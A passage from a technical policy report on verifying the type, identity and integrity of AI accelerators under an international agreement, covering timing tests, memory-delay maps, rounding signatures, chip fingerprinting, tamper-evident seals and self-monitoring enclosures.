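| H20 | 96 | 45 | 0.70 seconds |
| H100 | 80 | 61 | 0.95 seconds |

An H20 could conceal its missing memory better by storing data on neighbouring accelerators than on the host. The neighbours can send data at 450 gigabytes a second, so the H20 could fetch the missing 45 gigabytes in a tenth of a second. That is still more than three times too slow, but it leaves a smaller margin for normal variation in genuine results. The inspector can prevent the H20 from using its neighbours' memory by filling all eight accelerators' memories at once.

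The data used to fill a chip's memory have to be random, because the chip could rebuild a regular pattern instead of storing it. Filling the memory of a server with eight H200s takes more than a terabyte of random data. The inspector might have to bring it on a drive, which the owner would want to examine before anyone plugged it in. She should also fill slightly less than the full 141 gigabytes on each chip, because the driver and the test program need some memory.

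### Maps of memory delay

Chips also differ in how long each processing unit takes to access each part of the memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) maps these delays on five rented Nvidia accelerators. The intended user is a cloud customer who suspects that she has been given a different chip from the one she pays for, and who has no special access to the machine.

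Their program has one processing unit at a time read a chain of values from memory, each giving the address of the next, so that the reads can't overlap. It repeats this for every unit at each of 64 places spread across the memory, which produces a table of delays with one row per unit. The program then looks for the best way to divide the units into two groups with different delays.

| | V100 | H200 | B200 |
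|---|---|---|---|
| Processing units | 80 | 132 | 148 |
| Groups found | None | 66 and 66 | 74 and 74 |
| Correlation between the groups' delays | 0.00 | −0.95 | −0.76 |
| Extra delay for the far side, clock cycles | None | 31 | 30 |

The V100, from 2017, has one memory system that all its units reach about equally fast. The H200's fast on-chip memory has two halves, and each group of units is closer to one half than the other. The B200 has two dies, and a read that crosses from one to the other takes 308 clock cycles instead of 278, a difference of 15.5 nanoseconds.

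Alpay and Alpay also tested whether a map stays the same over time. They kept an RTX 5090, a gaming card, at full load for six hours, with 26.5 gigabytes of its memory in use, and took 358 maps, about one a minute. The median variation for a processing unit was 0.09 cycles, and every map had a correlation of more than 0.9997 with the first. The 30-cycle step on the B200 is over 300 times as large as that variation. This is good evidence that a map is stable on one chip for several hours, but they didn't test the effect of months of wear or a large change in temperature.

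In the paper, a simple classifier assigned the delay patterns of 358 processing units to the right one of two chips with 100% accuracy, even after the researchers had removed differences in average speed. This result is weaker than it looks because the chips were different products. The RTX 5090 has 170 processing units and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188, so an inspector could tell them apart by counting processing units. The researchers acknowledge this and leave comparisons between chips of the same model to other work, such as *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), which compared 24 H200s.

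The class result has a similar weakness. The H200 and the B200 both divide into equal halves with almost the same extra delay, so the clearest difference between them is again the number of units. Their correlations also differ, but these come from one chip of each model, which is too few to show how much chips of the same model vary.

An inspector also can't time a difference of 15 billionths of a second from outside the server, so she has to accept delays that the chip measured with its own clock and the owner's software passed on. She has no right answer to check them against either. Neither problem arises with a matrix product. The study condenses the measurements into a short file with a hash, but the hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the program wrote it, and a false set of delays would have an equally valid hash.

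The same study timed internet signals to estimate where the chips were. Timings from 168 measuring stations placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried. For the V100, the figure was 270 kilometres because the nearest reliable station was farther away.

### Rounding errors as a sign of the generation

Two accelerators that are both working properly can give slightly different answers to the same sum. A chip keeps only a limited number of binary places while it adds, and drops the rest. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked out how 11 Nvidia products do this, modelled it, and compared the models with real chips on up to ten million random inputs at a time.

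The last two rows of the table follow from their figures. Both sums have the same true answer, about 1.00000012, but some chips drop the small terms before adding them.

| | V100 | A100 | H100, H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products added at once, 16-bit inputs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Binary places kept, 16-bit inputs | 23 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Binary places kept, 8-bit inputs | Not supported | Not supported | 13 | 25 |
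| 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ | 1 | 1.00000012 | 1.00000012 | 1.00000012 |
| 1 + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ | 1 | 1 | 1.00000012 | 1.00000012 |

An inspector could use these two sums, and a third in 8-bit numbers, to sort the chips into four groups in well under a second. AMD's and Nvidia's chips also evaluate matrix products in significantly different ways, according to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026).

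But rounding reveals the design of the arithmetic circuits, which several products can share. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reports that the H100 and the H200 give identical results, as do the A100 and the RTX 3060, a much cheaper gaming card. The researchers did not test the H20, but it belongs to the same generation as the H100 and probably rounds in the same way. The two matching pairs suggest that rounding errors do not uniquely identify a chip's model, although Monfared and colleagues claim that they do and propose mixing them into their memory test for that reason.

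Rounding errors also build up over the billions of sums in an AI model and show up in its output. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use these errors to identify the hardware behind a rented model. When it was known which model was running, the method distinguished accelerators with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. It could not distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, a workstation card and a gaming card that do the same arithmetic.

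Software also affects these errors, because it decides the order in which a chip adds up long sums. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that different cards of the same model gave identical bits once the software version, number format and batch size were fixed. With these settings fixed, an inspector could compare a hash from the data center with one from her own H200. The comparison would also expose a chip that had saved time by using less precise arithmetic.

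An owner can imitate rounding errors in software. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the results of four Nvidia accelerators exactly, with no mismatch in 71 million intermediate values from one part of a language model. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a similar program. But the imitation is slow. By the paper's estimates, a top server processor would perform about 1.6 trillion operations a second, so the 32,768-square product would take it more than 40 seconds instead of 71 milliseconds. An inspector should therefore check the rounding and the time in the same test.

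### At least as capable, not at most

If a chip does W operations in T seconds, its speed is at least W/T. It may be higher, because a chip can always delay its answer. An inspector who gets a correct product in 71 milliseconds knows the chip is in the H200's class or better, but if the product takes 475 milliseconds, she knows only that the chip is at least as fast as an H20, and it could still be an H200.

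The same holds for the other properties. A chip can leave part of its memory unused, and an H100 can send data to neighbouring chips as slowly as an H800 does. A dummy or a weaker chip would fail a performance test, so these tests are strong evidence when an owner has to show that it has powerful chips, for example because it has promised to put 10,000 H200s under monitoring. But they are almost no evidence against the more valuable lie, which is to declare a strong chip as a weak one.

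This also undermines a method for checking software by timing it. In *SAGE* (2022), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues had an A100 compute a checksum of the program it was running. This work kept the chip so fully occupied that any tampering with the program would either slow it down or give a wrong result. But the method assumes that the inspector already knows the chip's exact model and clock speed, and that the machine contains no faster accelerator. A chip faster than the declared one could run a tampered program and still return the right checksum on time. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of such methods, notes the same weakness for small devices. An inspector therefore has to establish the chip's type by some other means before she can use timing to check its software.

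### Looking for an upper limit

To catch a powerful chip that is running slowly, the inspector needs evidence of its full capability that slowing the chip cannot hide. Memory maps, power draw and the die itself could each provide such evidence.

A memory map reflects the layout of a chip, which doesn't change when the chip slows down. An accurate map would therefore distinguish an H200 from a chip of the V100's generation at any speed. An H200 declared as an H20 would be harder to detect, because both belong to the same generation and would probably show the same two halves. The inspector would have to rely on the number of units, which is 132 for an H200 and 78 for an H20. But idle units don't appear on a map, so an H200 using only 78 of its units could match an H20's count. There seems to be no published map of an H20. The owner's software also delivers the map, so an inspector can't assume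 that it is accurate.

An inspector can measure power without the owner's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of an H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detector trained only on permitted work caught all 188 hidden bursts of AI training on the test day, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used a single chip and a small model, and it did not test whether the current can identify the kind of chip.

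Power draw is less useful for establishing a chip's type. The H20's rated maximum is 400 watts, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the H200's is 700. If a chip declared as an H20 ever draws 600 watts, the declaration is false. But an H200 running slowly could stay below 400 watts for the whole visit. Even with a permanent limit of 400 watts, an H200 that kept the efficiency of its rated maximum could do about 565 trillion operations a second, nearly four times the H20's peak.

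Leaving the sensor in place after the visit would be more useful. The inspector could record the current while the chip runs at its declared speed, and look later for work that doesn't match. This seems promising but would need new trials, because Kimpson designed his detector to use only the pattern of the current, not the amount. He also found that an owner who runs forbidden work during the first recording can blind the detector without setting off an alarm. The standard server module draws its power through the baseboard, so it has no separate cable to clamp.

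The die does set an upper limit on a chip's speed, because a chip can't use circuits it doesn't have. An infrared photograph that shows an A100's layout rules out an H100, however the chip behaves. For the H20, the limit is too high to be much use. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports that the H20 uses the H100's die, so a photograph and a timed product together would show only that the chip's speed is between 148 and 989 trillion operations a second.

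None of these probes narrows that range for a chip that has to go back into service. Where an H20 falls in the range depends on whether its limits are in fuses or in firmware, which the owner might later replace. The two sides could try to read the fuses by destroying a few chips chosen at random. They could also avoid the question by agreeing to count every chip at the full speed of its die. Each H20 would then count at nearly seven times its rated speed, which its owner would call unfair if the limits are permanent.

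## Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

The performance tests can't reliably tell one H200 from another, and attestation can do so only as long as nobody has extracted the chip's key. A physical fingerprint would identify an individual chip without any stored secret. It comes from small differences between chips that the factory can't control or deliberately reproduce.

### Why two chips of one model differ

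Transistors are now so small that slight variations in their size or chemistry make some switch faster than others. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that these variations change the clock frequency a die can reach and how much current it leaks. Ordinary users can notice the effect. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) covered more than 90% of the accelerators in several large clusters and found that performance among chips of the same model varied by 8% on average and by as much as 22%. The worst outliers were 1.5 times slower than the median.

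Chips of one model also differ in which of their processing units are switched off. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) mapped memory delays on two Nvidia L40 data center chips and told them apart every time. They think the difference in delays probably comes from both manufacturing variation and the pattern of disabled units. If the pattern matters most, the result may not extend to many chips. An L40 has two of its 144 units switched off, which allows only 10,296 patterns, so many L40s in a large population would share a pattern.

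A physically unclonable function, or PUF, creates a fingerprint by combining many small differences within one chip. Overall speed would make a poor fingerprint because thousands of chips share the same speed and it changes with cooling. According to *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), a PUF amplifies the random differences inside the die and suppresses noise from the environment. One way to do this is to compare the speeds of two parts of the chip. Heat slows both, so the same part often remains faster.

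The idea of a physical unclonable function (PUF) dates from 2002, as *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) recounts. Pappu and colleagues shone a laser through a token full of randomly placed particles and used the resulting speckle pattern to identify the token. Gassend and colleagues proposed a version for silicon the same year. Some chips now have special circuits for this purpose. Nvidia doesn't appear to offer inspectors such a circuit on its accelerators, so researchers have written programs that use the accelerator itself as the PUF.

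### Enrolment, challenge, response, comparison

A fingerprint check has four steps.

1. At enrolment, when everyone accepts that the chip is genuine, somebody runs the measuring program on it with many different starting numbers, called seeds, and stores the result for each.
2. At an inspection, the inspector picks a seed that she has not used before and sends it to the chip as the challenge.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns its response, a long list of numbers.
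4. The inspector compares the response with the stored one.

The same chip never gives exactly the same numbers twice, so the inspector can't demand a perfect match as she would with a hash. If the stored numbers are x₁, x₂, … and the new ones are y₁, y₂, …, she can add up the differences

D = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + …

and pass the chip if D is below a threshold. A strict threshold fails more genuine chips (false rejects), and a loose one passes more substitutes (false accepts). To choose it well, she needs to know how far apart two runs on one chip usually are, and how close together two different chips can be.

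As with attestation, each challenge has to be new, so the inspector needs a supply of seeds. Unlike a public key, the stored responses have to stay secret from the owner.

### From web browsers to the H200

The first researchers to fingerprint graphics processors of the same model were worried about privacy. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) showed in *DRAWNAPART* that a website could recognise a visitor's computer by the speed of its graphics processor. Their program, DrawnApart, gives one part of the processor a slow calculation and the rest a trivial one, so the total time depends on how fast that one part is. It repeats this for other parts and records the times.

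Among ten computers with the same Nvidia gaming card, the GTX 1650, DrawnApart identified the right one 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers also tested two identical computers with graphics built into the main processor. Swapping the hard drives didn't affect the identification, but when they swapped the processors, the fingerprint moved with the processor. This is encouraging for inspectors because technicians often move accelerators between servers.

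Later versions race threads, the small streams of work that a chip runs in parallel, against each other. *Poster: LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) uses the order in which threads acquire a shared lock. This method was 16 times faster than DrawnApart on six GTX 1650 machines and 1.5 times as accurate in the Chrome browser. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) describes a method that picked the right device out of 500 in 70% of cases.

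Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel adapted that last method to AI accelerators in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. In each round of their program, one thread on each of the chip's processing units waits for a short time and then tries to add one to a shared counter. The counter serves one thread at a time, so the number a thread reads is its place in the queue. The seed determines which thread takes part on each unit and how long it waits, so a different seed produces a different race. The fingerprint is the list of places from every unit and round.

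Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs for enrolment and the other two for testing, and averaged the results over the different ways of splitting the ten. The enrolled fingerprint with the smallest D belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Occasionally a chip gave a response far from its usual one, but when they took the better match of two test runs, they got 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. In a separate test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

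This is the best evidence so far that an inspector could fingerprint the chips she cares about. But the intervals are about as wide as 480 and 240 independent trials would give, while the runs came from only 24 chips. They are much better evidence of how well the method works on those 24 chips than of how well it would work on thousands of others.

| Study | Devices | Right device named | By guessing |
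|---|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Başaran | 2 L40s | 100% | 50% |
| Laor and colleagues, laboratory | 10 GTX 1650s | 95.8% | 10% |
| Tee and Happel, one run | 24 H200s | 98.8% | 4.2% |
| Hohentanner and colleagues | 500 devices | 70% | 0.2% |
| Laor and colleagues, volunteers | About 2,000 devices of many models | 9.2% | 0.05% |

The last row is for devices from which ten sets of measurements had already been collected. The two largest tests ran inside web browsers, on machines the researchers didn't control, so an inspector should do better. Still, none of these studies reliably identified individual chips among thousands.

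### One claimed identity or a whole register

In most inspections the owner tells the inspector which chip she is looking at, so she has to compare it with only one enrolled fingerprint. But if police seized accelerators without labels, for example, like the 23 baseboards that agents in the Houston smuggling case listed as unknown, she would have to search the register to find out whether they came from a declared site.

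When an inspector searches the register for a chip's fingerprint, any other chip in the register could match by accident. Suppose the threshold wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different chips. If she compares the chip only with the entry it is supposed to match, a substitute has a 0.01% chance of passing, however large the register is. In a search, the expected number of false matches grows with the register, and it grows much faster if she compares every chip with every other to look for duplicates.

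| Chips in the register | Expected false matches in one search | Expected false matches among all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 million |

At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, an inspector searching for a chip's fingerprint among 24 chips would probably never see a false match. Among a million chips, each search would return about 100 wrong chips along with the right one. To keep the chance of any false match in such a search near 1%, the inspector would need a false-match rate of one in 100 million.

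An experiment with 24 chips can't establish a false-match rate that low, because 24 chips make only 276 pairs. Even if none of the pairs had matched, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 false matches in each search of a million chips. Tee and Happel didn't set a match threshold or report a false-match rate. They always chose the chip with the nearest fingerprint, so their method would return a match even if the tested chip had never been registered.

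Using several seeds should help. If errors with different seeds were independent, requiring a match on two would reduce a false-accept rate of one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. But two chips that are alike on one seed may well be alike on the next, and each extra match required makes a genuine chip more likely to fail. A false-reject rate of 1% would mean 100 failures among 10,000 genuine chips, so the inspector would have to retest the chips that failed before accusing anyone.

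Searching for duplicates is also less reliable because the owner's software can easily spoil a chip's response, even though it can't easily produce the right response without the chip. A match is therefore evidence that two responses came from the same chip, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that they came from different chips. An owner who trucked the same hardware between two sites would have a reason to spoil the responses. Spoiling them doesn't help if every chip is already enrolled, because each chip has to match its own entry to pass.

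### Years, heat, repairs and updates

An accelerator may stay in service for five years or more, but Laor and colleagues tested stability in the laboratory for only 24 days. Accuracy in Chrome fell slightly over that time. Transistors slow down with use, and the most heavily used ones slow down most, so a chip's fingerprint will probably drift. An inspector could update the stored fingerprint at every visit, as long as the drift between visits is small. She would have to be sure she was following one chip as it aged, and not a series of slightly different chips.

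Restarting a chip may be a more immediate problem. Laor and colleagues trained their program on ten computers, but after a restart it identified the right one only 50.3% of the time. Some machines kept their fingerprints, while others changed a great deal with every restart. Inspections often involve shutting a server down, so a method with this weakness would be almost useless. Tee and Happel leave power cycles, transport and temperature to future work. Testing restarts would be inexpensive and seems to be the obvious next experiment.

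The evidence on heat is mixed. DrawnApart worked equally well from 26.4 to 37 °C, but busy accelerators run much hotter. Alpay and Başaran ran an L40 at full load for an hour, at 63 °C, and the average delay of each processing unit hardly changed, but the finer details did. A program trained to recognise individual units on the idle chip was right 99.2% of the time when the chip was idle, but only 8.5% under load. After training under load, it reached 91.4%. An inspector should therefore challenge a chip under the same load as at enrolment, which again means clearing the owner's work from it.

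Software updates can also make fingerprinting less accurate. DrawnApart's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% when Chrome moved from version 80 to 81, although training on both versions restored it. A new Nvidia driver or firmware version could have a similar effect on an H200, and a large operator will install many such updates in five years. The two sides could agree to run the test with one fixed driver, but going back to old firmware may be unsafe, and the chip may block it.

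Repairs should be easier to handle. If a technician replaces a faulty module, the new chip needs a new enrolment. If the technician replaces only the baseboard, the fingerprint should stay with the module, as the processor swap suggests. Replacing power supply parts on the module could change the fingerprint, since Laor and colleagues didn't control for changes in voltage.

### Could something else give the right answer?

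Manufacturers can't make a second chip with the same variations, but "unclonable" is still an aim, because the inspector sees only a list of numbers and anything that produces the right list will pass. Tee and Happel say the method is secure only if nobody without access to the chip can work out the response in the time allowed. They haven't shown this, and expect that doing so would take several rounds of attempts to break the method. Researchers have already built models that predict the responses of several older kinds of PUF.

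They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who could imitate the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one. This is a good deterrent but makes enrolment harder, because the inspector can only use a program that somebody ran on the chip at enrolment, out of the owner's sight.

A fingerprint doesn't prevent relays either. Tee and Happel want to catch them by timing the answer, but a run lasts 2.9 seconds, and 1% of variation in that time is long enough for light to travel to a chip 4,300 kilometres away and back, so the inspector would still have to unplug the cables.

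### Who enrols the chips

A fingerprint can show that a chip is the same one that somebody enrolled, but not that it was genuine at the time. If an owner enrols an H200 as an H20, the chip will match its H20 entry at every later visit. A chip that had a hidden function in its silicon from the start will also keep matching. Inspectors also have no reason to expect the fingerprint to change when somebody turns off a safeguard.

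Tee and Happel would register chips before they are sold. The factory is the best place for this, because the buyer hasn't yet touched the chip and can't see the seeds. Registering enough seeds for ten challenges a year over five years, which means fifty seeds with eight runs each, would take about 19 minutes per chip, and many chips could run at once. Registering enough for a new challenge every day for five years would take nearly 12 hours per chip.

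An inspector who relies on fingerprints recorded at the factory has to trust whoever runs the factory test. A Chinese inspector wouldn't accept a register that Nvidia had compiled, since Nvidia or its government could use the stored responses to fake responses from chips that aren't there. Each side would have to enrol the other's chips with its own seeds, on equipment that the other side couldn't watch.

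Millions of accelerators have already left the factory, so an inspector would have to enrol them at the first inspection. She would first have to establish each chip's type and condition by other means. She would also have to collect the fingerprints with the modules disconnected from the owner's host computers, or the owner could record every seed and response. Removing thousands of modules from their servers would be slow and would break some of them. A small random sample is more realistic, but she could then recognise only those chips at later visits.

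The inspector should enrol every chip at a site at the same time, and if possible at all of the owner's sites, so that the owner can't have the same chip registered twice. Any chips the owner hid beforehand would still be missing from the register. No fingerprinting test on Huawei's Ascend chips seems to have been published, so someone would first have to develop a method for them.

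## Seals and signs of tampering

A fingerprint is a property of the silicon, so it would probably stay the same if somebody soldered an extra part to the module's circuit board. Nuclear inspectors handle similar problems by sealing an object while they know its condition, then checking at the next visit whether anyone has opened it.

A seal is a tamper-evident measure. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use this term for a measure that lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. A tamper-resistant measure makes an attack too expensive for some, but not all, of the relevant attackers. A tamper-respondent device reacts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its secret keys. If an agreement provides for regular visits, tamper evidence may be all an inspector needs, because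 her job is to report violations rather than stop them.

### What somebody might have changed

An owner might disable a feature that reports where a chip is or what it is computing. If the feature depends on firmware or a setting, turning it off leaves no mark on the hardware, so attestation is a better check than a physical inspection. If it depends on a separate part on the board, inspectors may find that part missing or different.

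Added memory would let a chip run larger models than its declared type could. On a gaming card, the memory chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, where a skilled technician can swap them for higher-capacity ones. An H100's memory is inside the sealed package, so adding more would mean rebuilding the package, which is much harder.

Somebody may also have moved a processor to another board. The number in the die's fuses would move with it, but the module's serial number would not, because it is stored in a memory chip on the board. An inspector who recorded both numbers at enrolment could find the mismatch without opening anything.

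An inserted component may be the hardest alteration to find on a board, because it may be only a few millimetres across and a module's board already holds hundreds of small parts. Such a component could change or copy signals between the accelerator and the rest of the server. Changes inside the silicon leave no sign on the board.

### What soldering leaves behind

A grid of small solder balls attaches a large chip to its board. To remove the chip, a technician has to heat that part of the board until the solder melts, then heat it again to put the chip back. This work can leave several signs visible under a magnifying glass or microscope.

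- Flux is a chemical that cleans metal so that solder will stick to it. If nobody washes it off properly, it leaves a shiny or sticky film.
- Joints that a person soldered by hand often differ in shape and shine from the machine-made joints beside them.
- A replaced part may have a later date code than its neighbours, or come from another manufacturer.
- Makers often glue a large package to the board at its corners or underneath. A technician has to scrape this adhesive off, and the new adhesive rarely looks the same.
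- The board may be scratched, slightly brown or warped where it was hot.

An X-ray image shows the solder joints hidden under the package. Joints from a factory line are usually even in size and position. After rework, some may be off-centre or misshapen, or contain more gas bubbles. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for organisations to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

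An inspector can use an electrical test to check a board for tampering without seeing its parts. She sends signals of many frequencies into the wires that distribute power across the board and measures how strongly the board impedes each one. Every component on those wires affects the measurements, so adding or replacing a part changes them. This kind of test could already detect tampering, and *There's Waldo* describes a method that also identifies the modified component. The inspector needs an earlier measurement of the same board, or of a genuine one like it, for comparison, and the module would have to come out of the server.

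None of these signs proves much alone. Factories rework some new boards when a joint fails inspection, so a genuine module may show signs of rework when it is sold. A careful technician with good equipment can also leave very few visible traces.

### Repair shops in China

Removing processors from their boards and remounting them is an ordinary trade. For *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), reporters from Gamers Nexus, a computer hardware outlet, interviewed buyers, middlemen and repairers of Nvidia chips in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan. They found independent shops that salvage graphics processors from dead boards, mount them on new ones and fit more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. One man they met thought that removing a processor and replacing its solder balls was no big deal.

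US rules bar some of these chips from export to China. But Gamers Nexus describes the shops as repair shops that sometimes happen to work on restricted hardware, not as part of a smuggling operation. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of such work on a larger scale, with whole assembly lines rebuilding gaming cards for AI work in data centers.

Under an agreement, an inspector in Shenzhen could therefore find a processor on a board it didn't come with, along with new solder and extra memory, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone. The extra memory would still matter, because it lets the card do more than its declared model. The new solder by itself would show only that somebody had worked on the board. To determine whether the work was a violation, she would need to know what the board looked like before and why somebody opened it.

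O'Gara and colleagues suggest designing future accelerators so that their parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination. This would make secret swaps harder, but it would also put many honest repair shops out of business.

### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often has to determine whether anyone has opened a container since its last visit, which may have been three years ago. Its inspectors carry out over 2,000 inspections a year and, as of 2020, handled more than 15,000 metal cap seals a year, according to *Safeguarding the Future*, an IAEA call for better designs.

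The metal cap seal dates from the 1960s. An inspector passes a wire through the container's fastenings and snaps a copper and brass cap over the ends. The cap and its base have unique marks on the inside, which the agency records beforehand. At the next visit the inspector checks the wire, cuts it, and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the record. This means she usually doesn't get the result until after she has left the country.

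The agency has since adopted several seals that inspectors can check on the spot.

| Seal or method | What the inspector compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Marks inside the cap | A trip to headquarters |
| New passive seal | Patterns etched into aluminium and plastic | A handheld reader |
| Fibre-optic seal (Cobra) | The pattern of light from a bundle of cut fibres | A camera |
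| Electronic seal | A log of when the fibre loop opened and closed | Power and a reader |
| Reflective-particle tag | Reflections from crystals in hardened glue | A reader with four lights |
| Laser map | The surface of the container itself | A scanner |

The IAEA's new passive seal is no larger than a coin. According to the agency, whose inspectors verified 27,900 seals in 2021, the device that reads it also stores photographs of where the seal is and records who attached it and when. An electronic seal, unlike a passive one, shows when somebody opened it, so an inspector of a data center could compare that time with the owner's repair log. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that its newest electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four countries. It also reported that its seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were working more than 99.9% of the time, though that figure doesn't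 measure how well they resist attack.

Reflective-particle tags come from US-Soviet arms control. Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010) describe how an inspector applies a clear adhesive full of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, to the object being identified. The crystals set at random depths and angles. A reading device photographs the tag under light from each of four directions, and a flat copy would not reflect the light the same way in all four pictures. A tag placed across a joint can also serve as a seal, since opening the joint breaks the pattern.

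Laser mapping doesn't need a tag, because the scanner records the fine texture of the object itself. Inspectors used it in 2024 on casks of spent fuel in Canada. The agency also has laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a storage area, so each cask doesn't need its own seal. A data center could use a similar curtain for a room of spare accelerators that nobody needs to enter daily. It wouldn't be useful in an aisle where technicians work all day, because they would constantly set off the alarm.

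### Forty-three seconds

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico ran the most thorough independent tests of seals. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covers 198 seals beyond those the team had already examined. To defeat a seal, a tester had to open it and leave it, or a substitute, looking intact to whoever checked it later, so just cutting it off didn't count.

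By 2006 the team had studied 244 seal designs in detail, from cheap mechanical ones to expensive electronic ones. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and about 19% had some part in nuclear safeguards. The median time to defeat a seal was 43 seconds, and the mean was 1.4 minutes. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5, and repeating an attack cost nine cents.

Expensive seals were hardly better. Each extra dollar in price was associated with about a quarter of a second of extra attack time, and more advanced technology helped just as little. Parties to an agreement would therefore have little reason to expect the most sophisticated seal on the market to be more reliable.

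These results are about twenty years old and don't directly cover the IAEA's new seals, for which there seem to be no comparable public results. They also exclude the time needed to work out an attack. Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that a seal is only one part of a security programme, and that the programme doesn't necessarily fail if someone can defeat the seal.

A seal's value to an inspector depends heavily on how many seals the owner has to defeat. At 43 seconds each, one person would need 12 hours to defeat 1,000 seals. If each defeated seal has a 1% chance of looking wrong and the inspector checks all 1,000, she has a better than 99.9% chance of noticing at least one. The chance is 63% if she checks only 100 of them, and 1% if the owner needs to defeat only one seal and she checks it. These figures assume that the owner's mistakes are independent, and an owner who has practised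 on spare seals may make none. Seals are still much better evidence against a large violation than against a small one, as are the random checks that Harack and colleagues discuss.

### Photographs and seals on a server

On her first visit, an inspector can start building a baseline with a good camera. She photographs both sides of each module under the same light, with every part in focus, and each party keeps a signed copy so that neither can alter the pictures later. At the next visit, software compares the new photographs with the old ones and marks any part that has appeared, disappeared or changed. For a few modules she might add X-ray images of the joints under the package.

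Photographing every module would be slow at a site that is already running. At ten minutes a module, ten inspectors would need nearly seven weeks to photograph 16,384 accelerators, and each server would be off while they worked on it. Removing the heat sinks would add time and break some modules. It would be less disruptive to take the pictures before installation or during repairs, when a technician has the server open anyway. Electronics factories also photograph and X-ray many boards for quality control, so the maker may already have a baseline, but the inspector would have to trust the maker's images. As with fingerprints, a baseline can't show that a module was genuine when the baseline was recorded.

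After taking the photographs, the inspector can seal the server's lid, or put a tag across the edge of each module and the board beneath it. Seals used in nuclear inspections would need some adaptation, because servers have no fastenings for a wire loop and an owner would object to loose metal near live electronics. An adhesive tag on a module would have to survive years of heat without changing enough to fail a later comparison. It also must not block airflow or technicians' access to the fans.

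A seal on a server's lid only reveals entry through the lid. The server has air holes and sockets, and its owner can change firmware over the network without touching the seal. An attacker might also drill through the enclosure wall and fill the hole. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, has worked on a material to reveal this kind of tampering. In *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response*, Smartt, Corbin and colleagues compare the material to skin with a bruise that never heals. An inspector could see the damage with the naked eye, and the attacker couldn't repair it. This would be useful in a data center, where an inspector could check hundreds of enclosures on one walk.

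### Enclosures that react

Some researchers want to put each accelerator, server or rack inside an enclosure that monitors itself. Banks and certificate companies have used small security devices of this kind for decades. A fine mesh of wires runs through the walls of these devices, which erase their keys if anything breaks the mesh.

Heat is the main obstacle to building a tamper-detecting enclosure for an accelerator. An H200 can draw 700 watts, far more than a typical security device, and the heat has to leave through the same wall that keeps attackers out. Air cooling needs holes in the wall, and liquid cooling needs pipes through it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the sensors also need power during shipment and blackouts. One way to avoid this is to derive a secret key from the enclosure's electrical properties, so that damage to the wall destroys the key even with the power off.

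Other designs fill the enclosure with radio waves. The waves bounce off everything inside, and a new object changes the pattern at the receiver. In laboratory tests under ideal conditions, a system published in 2022 could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside a case. But that design relied on attackers being unable to predict the effect of tampering. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might predict it by copying or simulating the enclosure. Its version adds a surface whose reflections the defender can change, which makes the signals harder to fake and helps the system cope better with moving fans. This improves protection for servers in general, but an owner who holds the enclosure for five years has more time to work on defeating it than most attackers do.

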